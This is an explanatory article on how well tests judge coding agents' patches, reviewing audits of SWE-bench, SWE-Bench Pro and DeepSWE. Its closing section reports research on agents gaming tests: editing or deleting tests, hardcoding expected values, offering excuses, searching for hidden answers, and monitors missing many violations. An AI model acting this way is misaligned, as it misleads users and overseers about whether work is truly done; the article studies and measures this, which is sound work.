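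False alarms also occur without the checker, though. When Wynter asked agents without it to review changes that had no defects, they usually edited the code anyway. With the checker, which reported nothing to fix, they made no code edits.

### Do agents do better in typed languages?

GitHub argues that types matter more when developers haven't written the code themselves, and notes that TypeScript became the most used language on its site in August 2025. It attributes part of that growth to frameworks that set up projects in TypeScript by default, and says the evidence for a link with AI is correlational. A language's popularity doesn't show that agents make fewer mistakes in it.

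Endoh's experiment compared 13 languages. Ruby, Python and JavaScript were the cheapest, at $0.36 to $0.39 per program, while Go and Java cost $0.50, TypeScript $0.62 and Haskell $0.74. Dynamic typing can't fully explain the lower costs, because Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamically typed and cost more than Go and Java. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby, suggests that models were trained on far more code in the three cheapest languages. Only three of 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell, and a wrong file path in the test script caused the two Rust failures. The task was too easy to show whether types prevent faults, and Endoh accepts that they may be worthwhile in larger projects.

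There is no good evidence yet that agents succeed more often in typed languages. The case for types therefore depends on whether the share of faults they catch justifies the added money and time. In Endoh's experiment, strict checking added 19 cents and 51 seconds to an agent's work on a Python program of about 300 lines. If checking prevents one fault per hundred such programs, and a programmer would need an hour to trace that fault, the hour saved is worth more than the added 19 cents per program at any wage above $19 an hour.

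## How often is a patch that passes the tests wrong?

Researchers were measuring this before language models could write patches. Earlier repair tools took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed, and tried changes until every test passed. The best known of them, GenProg, deleted statements in the code that the failing tests executed, or copied in statements from elsewhere in the program. It kept the variants that passed more tests and recombined them.

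### Repair programs before language models

GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches, and the ones from two related programs, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They checked whether each patch gave the right output on its own test inputs, and then whether it was correct. The last row of the table is for Kali, a program they built that can only remove functionality.

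| Repair program | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | n/a | 27 | 3 |

More than half of the reported fixes weren't even plausible. Some acceptance scripts checked only that the patched program exited without signalling an error, not what it printed. Suppose a program prints the median of a list but crashes on an empty one. Such a script would accept a patch that stops the crash by making the program exit immediately for every list. Wu and colleagues add that when the program under repair was the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter itself was used in judging its test results.

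The plausible patches were mostly wrong too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches (it often produced several for one bug), 104 had the same effect as a single deletion. Some deletions removed features people wanted, and others opened security holes. This led Qi and colleagues to build Kali, which can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or make a function return early. Kali did at least as well as the three programs it imitated. Deleting code often passes the tests because a test suite may have a test for the bug but hardly any for the feature around it.

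When Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches, possibly because it could rarely construct a correct one. A later program, SPR, searched a set of changes that included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could construct only 3 of those. But searching a wider range of changes also turns up more wrong patches, as Fan Long and Martin Rinard found in the analysis of SPR and Prophet mentioned earlier.

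Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, judged patches by tests that weren't used to produce them. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short C programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers, from an introductory programming course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the text of the assignment, and the other came mostly from a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution. The repair tools GenProg and RSRepair used one suite to produce patches, and the researchers used the other to check them.

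The patches often broke behaviour that the visible tests didn't cover. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when the test suite covered more of the program, and when the tests came from the instructor rather than being generated. Trimming each patch to its smallest form made no difference.

These results may not carry over to coding agents. A repair program searches for whatever passes the tests that will judge it, but an agent on SWE-bench never sees the grading tests, so its wrong patches pass only by chance. Its error rate should therefore be lower than GenProg's, which was 16 wrong patches out of 18. The difference narrows when agents revise their work against tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of them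 failed the withheld tests. After the model revised its patches against the generated tests, 251 passed those tests, but 64 of them failed the withheld ones. Revision increased the number of patches that passed the generated tests by 22, but the number that also passed the withheld tests by only 8.

### Audits of agents' patches

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches that SWE-agent, running GPT-4, had written for the original SWE-bench. All of them had passed their tests. The researchers judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, together 27%. They blamed weak tests for letting these through, along with another 9 that changed different files or functions from the reference patch. In 82 further cases the issue or its comments already contained the solution, which is a good reason to discount the agent's success but doesn't make the patch wrong.

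On SWE-bench Verified, 25 of the 112 patches that passed the tests (22%) were incorrect or incomplete. The benchmark's human screening made little difference, which is unsurprising because the reviewers had rated the tests only for the risk of rejecting valid solutions.

A simple improvement is to run all of a project's existing tests, not only the test files that the human pull request changed. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 passing patches on Verified and ran every test file in each project. After excluding unreliable tests and tests of coding style, they found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed. In one Django task, the agent had to write session data in an older format. Its patch passed the grading tests, but Django's function for reading that format couldn't decode the result. An existing test in another file would have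 revealed this.

Some patches were recorded as passing because SWE-bench misread the test log. To find out which tests passed, it uses a script that searches the log for certain patterns of text. In another Django task, the entry for one test ran over two lines, and the script recorded the phrase "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repaired the script. The repair alone showed that 64 patches on SWE-bench Lite (a subset of 300 bug fixes) and 79 on Verified had been wrongly marked as passing.

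They also had GPT-4o write additional tests. One task concerned a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, some of them missing. The original test had missing values in both *x* and *y*. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that removes the missing values from each list separately, then raises an error if the lists differ in length. The patch passed the original test, but it fails whenever a value is missing only from *x*. If *x* and *y* each lacked one value in different rows, the lengths would match and the function would fit a curve to the wrong pairs without raising an error.

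The new tests revealed gaps in 26 Verified tasks, where they rejected 92 of 584 passing patches (16%), and in 23 Lite tasks, where they rejected 170 of 599 (28%). These percentages cover only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak, so they are of little use for estimating how often a passing patch is wrong in general.

### Tests designed to expose wrong patches

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for all of SWE-bench Verified and ran them on the 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked submissions at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the measured rate of wrong patches depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

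Their method has two stages. In the first, GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests and writes more tests. It then loosens any that seem tied to one particular solution, such as a test that requires the exact wording of an error message. A separate program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of these that no test has executed.

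A test can execute a line without checking its result, so the second stage uses *mutation testing*, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. GPT-5 writes versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. For example, one issue was a request for a file reader in the astronomy library Astropy to accept commands in upper or lower case, including the word "NO" for a missing value. The planted version accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". If such a version passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. Sometimes a supposedly faulty version behaves exactly like the reference, and if the new tests reject it, GPT-5 loosens them.

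The simplest step, the first batch of generated tests, rejected at least one passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Aiming tests at unexecuted lines raised this to 198, and using the planted faults raised it to 251.

An example from Django shows how a single gap can let many patches through. The issue asked for a change in how Django starts the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database, so that it passes the password in an environment variable called PGPASSWORD. The highest-ranked submission wrote:

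```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The original test used the password `'secret'`, which is text, and this code handles it correctly. But if someone's settings contain the number 12345 as the password, Python can't start the client, because environment variables must be text. The reference patch avoids this by converting the password to text with `str(passwd)`. A new test with a password that isn't text rejected 25 patches that left out the conversion.

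It is debatable whether those 25 patches are wrong. The request, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the requirement comes from the reference patch. Someone who thinks a password setting should always be text could reasonably accept all 25.

Tests written with the reference patch in view can also impose requirements that nobody intended. A task from the testing tool pytest asked for a safe way to display binary data. The reference patch happened to shorten the display to 42 characters, and a generated test then demanded at most 42. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, found tests of this kind in 53, and revised or removed them by hand. Those 53 tasks account for nearly a quarter of the rejected patches, and leaving them out reduces the number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. Yu, Cao and colleagues call the 53 in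 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with such tests, which could be quite different from the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

Two of the researchers read a sample of 100 rejected patches to see what had gone wrong. They attributed 47 to logic errors, 35 to incomplete fixes, 7 to type mismatches, 6 to mishandled boundary cases, 1 to an off-by-one index and 4 to other errors. One logic error concerned Django's "Save as new" button, which creates a copy of a record. According to the issue, Django should show the button to users with permission to add records, rather than to those with permission to change them. The agent's patch required both permissions, and none of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them.

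The paper's ICML conference slides give 46 logic errors and 29 incomplete fixes instead, so the boundaries between the categories are loose. The slides report agreement of 0.67 between the two readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Neither the paper nor the slides have a category for correct patches that the tests rejected by mistake. The sample therefore helps show how patches fail but can't confirm the 19.8%.

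### When is a difference an error?

Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, uses differential testing to compare each passing patch with the reference patch. It gives GPT-4o mini both patches and the code that calls the changed functions, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on both versions to exclude unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%), and 215 of those 260 had passed the project's full test suite.

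They then inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and classified 22 as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain. Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the issue but broke something else. For example, the algebra library SymPy wrongly rejected some points for having imaginary coordinates when users switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check in that case, so SymPy also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. Another 6 patches fixed only part of the problem, 3 added unrelated harmful changes, and 2 contained plain mistakes such as a reference to an undefined name. Running every test in the project would have caught only 11 of the 22.

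Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only on inputs for which the program had no defined behaviour. The other two differed because the human developer had also made a change unrelated to the issue.

The 51 uncertain patches differed from the reference patches in ways the issue didn't settle. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure to a file crashed because one part of it, the canvas, couldn't be saved. The agent's patch leaves the canvas out and keeps it empty when the figure is loaded, which is a common solution. The reference patch makes the canvas available after loading. The issue was only about the crash, and an empty canvas might be harmless or might break someone's program.

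The estimate depends heavily on how these cases are counted. If the sample is representative, about 74 of the 260 differing patches are definitely incorrect. Adding the 23 patches that failed the full suite without PatchDiff detecting a difference gives about 97 of 877, or 11%. If every uncertain patch were also wrong, the figure would be 31%. Most of the gap between 11% and 31% therefore comes from behaviour that nobody specified, and better tests can't narrow it until someone decides what the program should do.

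Human judgments of patches are also uncertain. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on only 118 patches. In another study, generated tests flagged as incorrect 16 of 257 patches that researchers had labelled correct. Closer inspection showed that 10 of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other 6 were false alarms.

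One example in Aleithan and colleagues also looks doubtful. A Django issue asked for a way to go through an ordered set backwards. They say the reference patch reverses the dictionary that stores the set, the agent's patch reverses only the keys, and the outputs are entirely different. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches as described should produce the same sequence.

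### Why the rates can't be combined

| Audit | Patches examined | What the count means | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 passing patches by one agent | Readers judged the patch incorrect or incomplete | 69 (27%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 passing patches by three agents | Fails an existing test elsewhere in the project | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Behaves differently from the reference patch | 260 (29.6%) |
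| Wang and colleagues | 77 of those 260 | Readers judged the patch incorrect | 22 (28.6%) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584 passing patches on 26 tasks with weak tests | Fails an added test | 92 (15.8%) |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 passing patches from 30 submissions | Fails a strengthened test | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The three counts of failed tests can't be combined into a meaningful error rate. Their total, 2,344 of 12,502 passing patches (19%), wouldn't describe any real group of patches, since the 584 come from tasks chosen because their tests had failed to catch something, while the 877 and the 11,041 cover every passing patch of the chosen agents. Failing a test that the project's own developers wrote is also stronger evidence of a fault than failing one that a language model wrote after reading the reference patch. Wu and colleagues, who compared 33 studies of patch correctness,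 kept each count with its own denominator for reasons like these.

The results are also less precise than the large totals suggest. The 11,041 patches are attempts at only 500 tasks, about 22 per task, so one missing test case can add many rejections, as in the password example. The audits also overlap, since Verified is a subset of the original SWE-bench, so some of their evidence that many passing patches are wrong comes from the same weak tests.

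The rates also don't transfer directly to another benchmark. Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their method to 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed. In 97 of them (65%), the strengthened tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the original tests, compared with 50% of the tasks in Verified. Pro is the harder benchmark, with the best agent's score 33 points lower than on Verified, so harder tasks don't necessarily have stronger tests, even when they come with a written list of requirements.

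### Which models wrote the patches?

Wang and colleagues studied three agent systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, which solved between 53% and 62% of Verified according to the original tests. *SWE-ABS* covers more recent patches and includes results for many models in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works only through shell commands. Using the same simple agent makes the models easier to compare. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores in *SWE-ABS*, on the assumption that the strengthened tests are always right and that every failed task means a wrong patch.

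| Model | Tasks passed, original tests | Tasks passed, strengthened tests | Passing patches that are wrong | Wrong patches that the original tests accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 71.8% | 56.8% | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 65.0% | 48.6% | 25% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.0% | 43.4% | 28% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 40.8% | 24% | 22% |
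| GPT-5 nano | 34.8% | 22.8% | 34% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.8% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.0% | 5.6% | 30% | 3% |

The last column is the false acceptance rate *a* from earlier, and it rises with the strength of the model, as it did on HumanEval. A likely reason is that a weak model's wrong patch often fails to fix even the example in the issue, while a strong model's fixes the example but misses something that few tests check. Stronger models write fewer wrong patches, but a larger share of those pass, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Claude Opus 4.5 passes more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o, but the share of its passing patches that are wrong is only six points lower.

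The software around the model also seems to matter. In OpenHands, a more elaborate agent than mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 passed 71.8% of the tasks, and the strengthened tests rejected 15% of its passing patches, compared with 25% in mini-SWE-agent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate was 14% in an agent from the company Sonar and 23% in mini-SWE-agent. The settings may not have been identical, and it's unclear from the scores which feature of the larger agents helped.

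The newest models in these audits date from November and December 2025, so none of the rates describes a model released in 2026.

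## When do tests reject correct work?

Suppose someone files an issue because `median` returns 3 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The developer who fixes it puts the averaging in a new helper function called `middle_pair` and writes one test for the helper and one for the median. An agent working from the same issue averages the two middle entries inside `median` itself. Its function returns 2.5, but the patch fails because the developer's test file tries to import `middle_pair`, which doesn't exist in the agent's code, and stops with an error.

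There is nothing wrong with that test in the developer's own project, where the helper exists and the test will warn the next person who breaks it. It becomes unfair when a benchmark applies it to everyone else's solutions. When a benchmark confirms that the reference patch passes, this shows that a patch can pass, but not that every correct patch will, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*

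A form field for dates in Django crashed when a request contained an enormous year. The bug report doesn't say what the field should return instead, but the test requires the exact text "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, note that the field already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a fix that does the same stops the crash but fails the test. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) discusses 15 submitted patches, 13 of which extended the existing error handler.

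### Is the test or the description at fault?

If the requester would be happy with the agent's version, the test of the helper in the median task is too strict, and one could delete it. But if another program needs to call `middle_pair`, the issue left out a real requirement, and one could add a sentence asking for a function with that name.

Task descriptions are often incomplete. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, in which 10% lacked information that a solver needed, such as a name or an exact string. Descriptions can also be misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specifies a single space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the description will fail.

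### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the problems they found. OpenAI published the results in February as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

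At least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flawed tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In another 18.8%, they checked features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other problems. One overly strict test came from pylint, a linter for Python. The issue asked for type hints to appear in the diagrams that pylint draws, but the test file imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the human developer had introduced and that wasn't mentioned in the issue. Neither SWE-bench's filter for such names nor the screening for Verified caught it.

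The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among the 138 audited, which were sampled from tasks that models often failed. Good models will often fail a test that rejects correct work, so such a sample will contain many of these tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported 59.4% as a share of the benchmark's tasks, but the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the audit didn't examine 362 of the 500 tasks.

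Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a similar concentration of unfair tests among unsolved tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench. They had two language models look for unfair tests, and counted a test as unfair only if it rejected an alternative patch that the models considered reasonable. In a sample of 512 tasks, such tests appeared in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

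A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the human fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the task description. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Higher scores on such tasks may therefore reflect more memorization of the benchmark's source code rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

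### How common are unfair tests in the whole benchmark?

Aggarwal and Hu tried to estimate this by giving two language models each task's description and reproduction tests, but not its reference patch. They asked each model to consider the correct fixes that competent developers might write without seeing the tests, and to predict whether all of them would pass. They flagged a task only if both models predicted that at least one would fail. On tasks whose status was already known from human reviews and agents' results, this method flagged 89% of those with unfair tests and 4% of those without.

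Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro (35%). The higher figure for Pro is surprising, since its task descriptions include requirements based on the tests, but these evidently leave out many details. The error rate on Pro is less certain because they had no Pro tasks they knew to be fair.

The researchers then checked the flags on Verified by running code. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the flagged tests wherever the description left a choice open. The loosened tests still had to reject the original code and accept the reference patch. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the reproduction tests, 61% now passed. But loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these patches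 came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected missed a case related to the one in the issue.

Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 best submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat this gain as an upper bound.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI later audited the benchmark it had recommended and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified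 249 as broken (34.1% of the 731). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has retracted its recommendation.

These percentages, unlike the 59.4%, are shares of the whole public set. They could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. The audit sorts the flaws into four kinds:

| Flaw | Example | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
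| Overly strict tests | The test imports `get_annotation`, a name the developer happened to choose | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified description | The developer fixed three faults in one pull request, but the description mentions only one | Work that does everything the description asks fails |
| Misleading description | The description calls for one space and the test expects two | Work that follows the instructions fails |
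| Low-coverage tests | The test tries only one list of even length | Incomplete work passes |

The second example is a real task from Verified, based on SymPy. In February, OpenAI classified it under tests that are "too wide", and in July it renamed that category "underspecified prompts". Both names describe the same mismatch between the prompt and the tests, and changing either one can fix it.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models were already passing 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if they passed all the others. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes. Engineers cited them as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated pipeline.

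*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a more extensive repair. A review of all 731 tasks led to changes in 391 and the removal of another 89, so defects affected 66% of the benchmark. That is about twice OpenAI's estimate, perhaps because the figure includes smaller defects, such as descriptions that reveal what the tests check. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the work and validated each repair by having someone implement the task without seeing the existing solution.

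Many of the repairs changed the task descriptions rather than the tests. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) compares the old and new versions of 71 tasks. The revision changed only the description in 37 of them, the tests but not the reference patch in 28, and the reference patch in 3. The other 3 had no important changes.

### Datacurve's comparison

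The startup Datacurve built DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks in five programming languages. People wrote its tests by hand, instead of taking them from pull requests, so that any implementation with the requested functionality would pass.

When DeepSWE was released in May 2026, Datacurve compared its tests with those of SWE-Bench Pro, VentureBeat reported. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and asked a language model to judge whether the patches were correct. By the model's judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. One attempt was rejected because the agent had put some logic directly into a function, while the tests tried to import the private helper that held this logic in the original developer's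 code.

Datacurve was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and its judge was a language model, which may share the agents' misreadings. It is also unclear what the percentages measure, but they are probably shares of all attempts, because they add up to 32.5% and VentureBeat reports that about a third of the verdicts on SWE-Bench Pro were wrong. If half of the attempts were correct, the rates *a* and *b* from earlier would then be 17% and 48%. VentureBeat's wording instead makes 8.5% a share of the wrong solutions and 24% a share of the correct ones, which would make them *a* and *b* themselves, but then the overall error rate couldn't be higher than 24%.

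In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether DeepSWE's graders would reject patches with missing code. They took the reference patch for each task, removed one *hunk* (a block of neighbouring changes) at a time and graded what was left. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. They left out seven other tasks because the complete reference patch didn't get full marks in their setup or its result varied between runs.

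This doesn't directly contradict Datacurve's 0.3%. The tests for the 36 tasks could pass a wrong patch, but agents may rarely leave out the untested piece. Some of the untested pieces may also be things the task didn't ask for. Still, gaps in a third of the tasks are a good reason not to treat a pass on DeepSWE as proof of a complete solution.

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined actual attempts instead. They found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts across DeepSWE and four other benchmarks violated a requirement of the task. They don't attribute every difference from the reference solution to the agent. In one DeepSWE task, the reference solution handles file names containing a colon, but the task description only implies that this is necessary, so they classified this as a defect in the description.

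### The trade-off

Stricter tests catch more errors but also reject more valid alternatives. Some of the strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS*, for example, were unfair until the researchers corrected them by hand. Aggarwal and Hu, by contrast, repaired a pylint test by loosening it to accept any absolute path containing the name "pylint". Correct fixes then passed, but so would a fix that returned the wrong path `/tmp/pylint`.

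Tests that agents write tend to be too strict. Zhang, Bai and colleagues had agents write graders for command-line tasks without seeing the reference solutions. The graders from their own system accepted only 45% of those solutions. Their system instructs the agent to check outcomes rather than implementation details, and to make each check as loose as it can be while still rejecting wrong work. On customer-service tasks, the graders' chance-corrected agreement with the official verdicts was 0.79 with these instructions and 0.25 without them. Without the instructions, the agent wrote more checks and its graders rejected more correct work.

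The trade-off is worst when a test checks behaviour that the description leaves open. If the description asks for the mean of the two middle entries, a test that requires 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] catches the faulty function without rejecting any correct one. A test that requires a helper called `middle_pair` rejects correct functions that lack it, and it catches no wrong median that an ordinary test would miss.

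The method in Yao and colleagues relies on this difference. One model writes tests for the requirements in the description and keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes. A second model then discards any test of behaviour that the description doesn't request, without using the reference solution to infer requirements. The method can therefore add strict tests without requiring every patch to resemble the reference, but it depends on how well the description separates required from optional behaviour.

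### What if a team's tickets are vaguer?

Task descriptions average 4,614 characters in SWE-Bench Pro and 2,158 in DeepSWE, while a ticket in a team's own tracker may be a single line. Benchmark builders often remove ambiguous issues, as Deng and colleagues note, but a team can't remove them from its work, so it should expect more mismatches between its requests and its tests than a carefully repaired benchmark has. Wu and colleagues point out that solving an original issue and solving a curated specification are different tasks. A high score on a benchmark with detailed requirements is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle one-line tickets.

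Teams have an advantage over benchmarks because their agents can usually read the tests. If a test requires `middle_pair`, the agent can add the function in one revision after the first failure. A contradiction between the ticket and the test is more serious, because an agent that can see the test may produce the two spaces needed to pass, and nobody will notice that the ticket specified one.

When a patch fails, it therefore helps to compare the failing assertion with the ticket before reading the code. If the ticket doesn't specify the detail being tested, someone has to decide whether it matters, then either add it to the ticket or remove it from the test. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues added missing requirements to task descriptions, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each task, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding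 a single sentence raised the number of passes from zero to seven.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should publish the hidden requirements their tests assume. A team can do the same by listing in the ticket any names, messages and formats its tests require, but not every ticket needs this. If several independent attempts fail on the same assertion, there is good reason to check the test first, though the agents may all have made the same mistake.

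## Do agents weaken or game the tests?

Suppose an agent has a ticket that reads "median of [1, 2, 3, 4] comes out as 3" and a failing test that expects 2.5. It can fix the program and make the test pass by averaging the two middle entries. It can also delete the test, change the expected value to 3, or add a line that returns 2.5 for that one list. These alternatives leave the bug in place. They are ways of *gaming the tests*, which means getting them to pass without meeting the specification. Researchers also call this *reward hacking*. An agent that silences a type error instead of fixing it games the type checker in much the same way.

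If an agent can change the expected value to whatever its function returns, every function passes, and a pass is no evidence at all.

Training can encourage models to game tests. Developers improve coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program rewards the attempts that pass the tests, and training makes the behaviour in those attempts more likely. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that this reinforces a shortcut just as it would a real solution. If a model fixes a hard bug honestly in 2% of its attempts and games the test in another 10%, five of every six rewards go to gaming. Gui also found that nearly every model searched for the answers even in a sealed environment that didn't contain them, mostly on the hardest of 20 tasks.

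### Tests that contradict the specification

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to count how often agents game the tests, because an honest fix and a gamed one both show up as a pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the specification. In the "one-off" variant, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require the median of [3, 1, 2] to be 3. In the "conflicting" variant, the wrong assertion appears alongside the original, so the median would have to be both 2 and 3. The agent is instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test is inconsistent with the specification. An agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, so every pass means the agent violated the instructions.

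The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, they kept an alteration only if both the reference patch and an empty patch failed the new tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, and got feedback on failed submissions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench, the one-off rate may be higher than the conflicting rate because an agent can pass by treating the wrong value as what the project wants. In one task, Django's MySQL code had to use new option names in place of deprecated ones, but the altered test expected the old name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that preferred the old name and called this backward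 compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Programmers also sometimes trust a test over a vague issue, so agents don't always break the instructions deliberately, though every pass on these tasks does break them.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models gamed the tests mainly by editing them, which accounted for more than 79% of their violations. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including writing code to fit the particular tests.

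Zhong and colleagues then tried several ways to reduce these rates:

| Measure | Tasks | GPT-5's rate of gaming | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting, LiveCodeBench | From 92% to 1% | o3: from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions | Conflicting, SWE-bench | From 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: from 55% to 50% |
| Option to stop and report | Conflicting, SWE-bench | From 54% to 9% | o3: from 49% to 12%; much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
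| Read-only tests | SWE-bench | Edits no longer count, but other methods remain | Works especially well for Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Hidden tests | SWE-bench | Near zero | Near zero |

All the LiveCodeBench instructions forbade editing the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to pass every test, while the strictest told it to look for flawed tests, stop if it found one, and not contort its code to pass.

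Under the strict instructions, the agent was already supposed to stop, but the program running it kept prompting it for another submission. The option to report let the agent end the run and call for a person by using a given phrase. This greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models, so some of their gaming seems to have come from having no other way to finish.

Having a second model read the transcripts is less reliable. Claude models caught 86–89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the changes are more complex.

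### Do agents game ordinary tests?

The 76% rate was measured under provocation, since every task had a bad test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) instead used 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems without changing the content of their tests. The agents could see and edit most of the tests, but the researchers held back up to ten per problem. The tests for nine problems were unfair because they accepted only one of several valid outputs or contradicted the problem statement.

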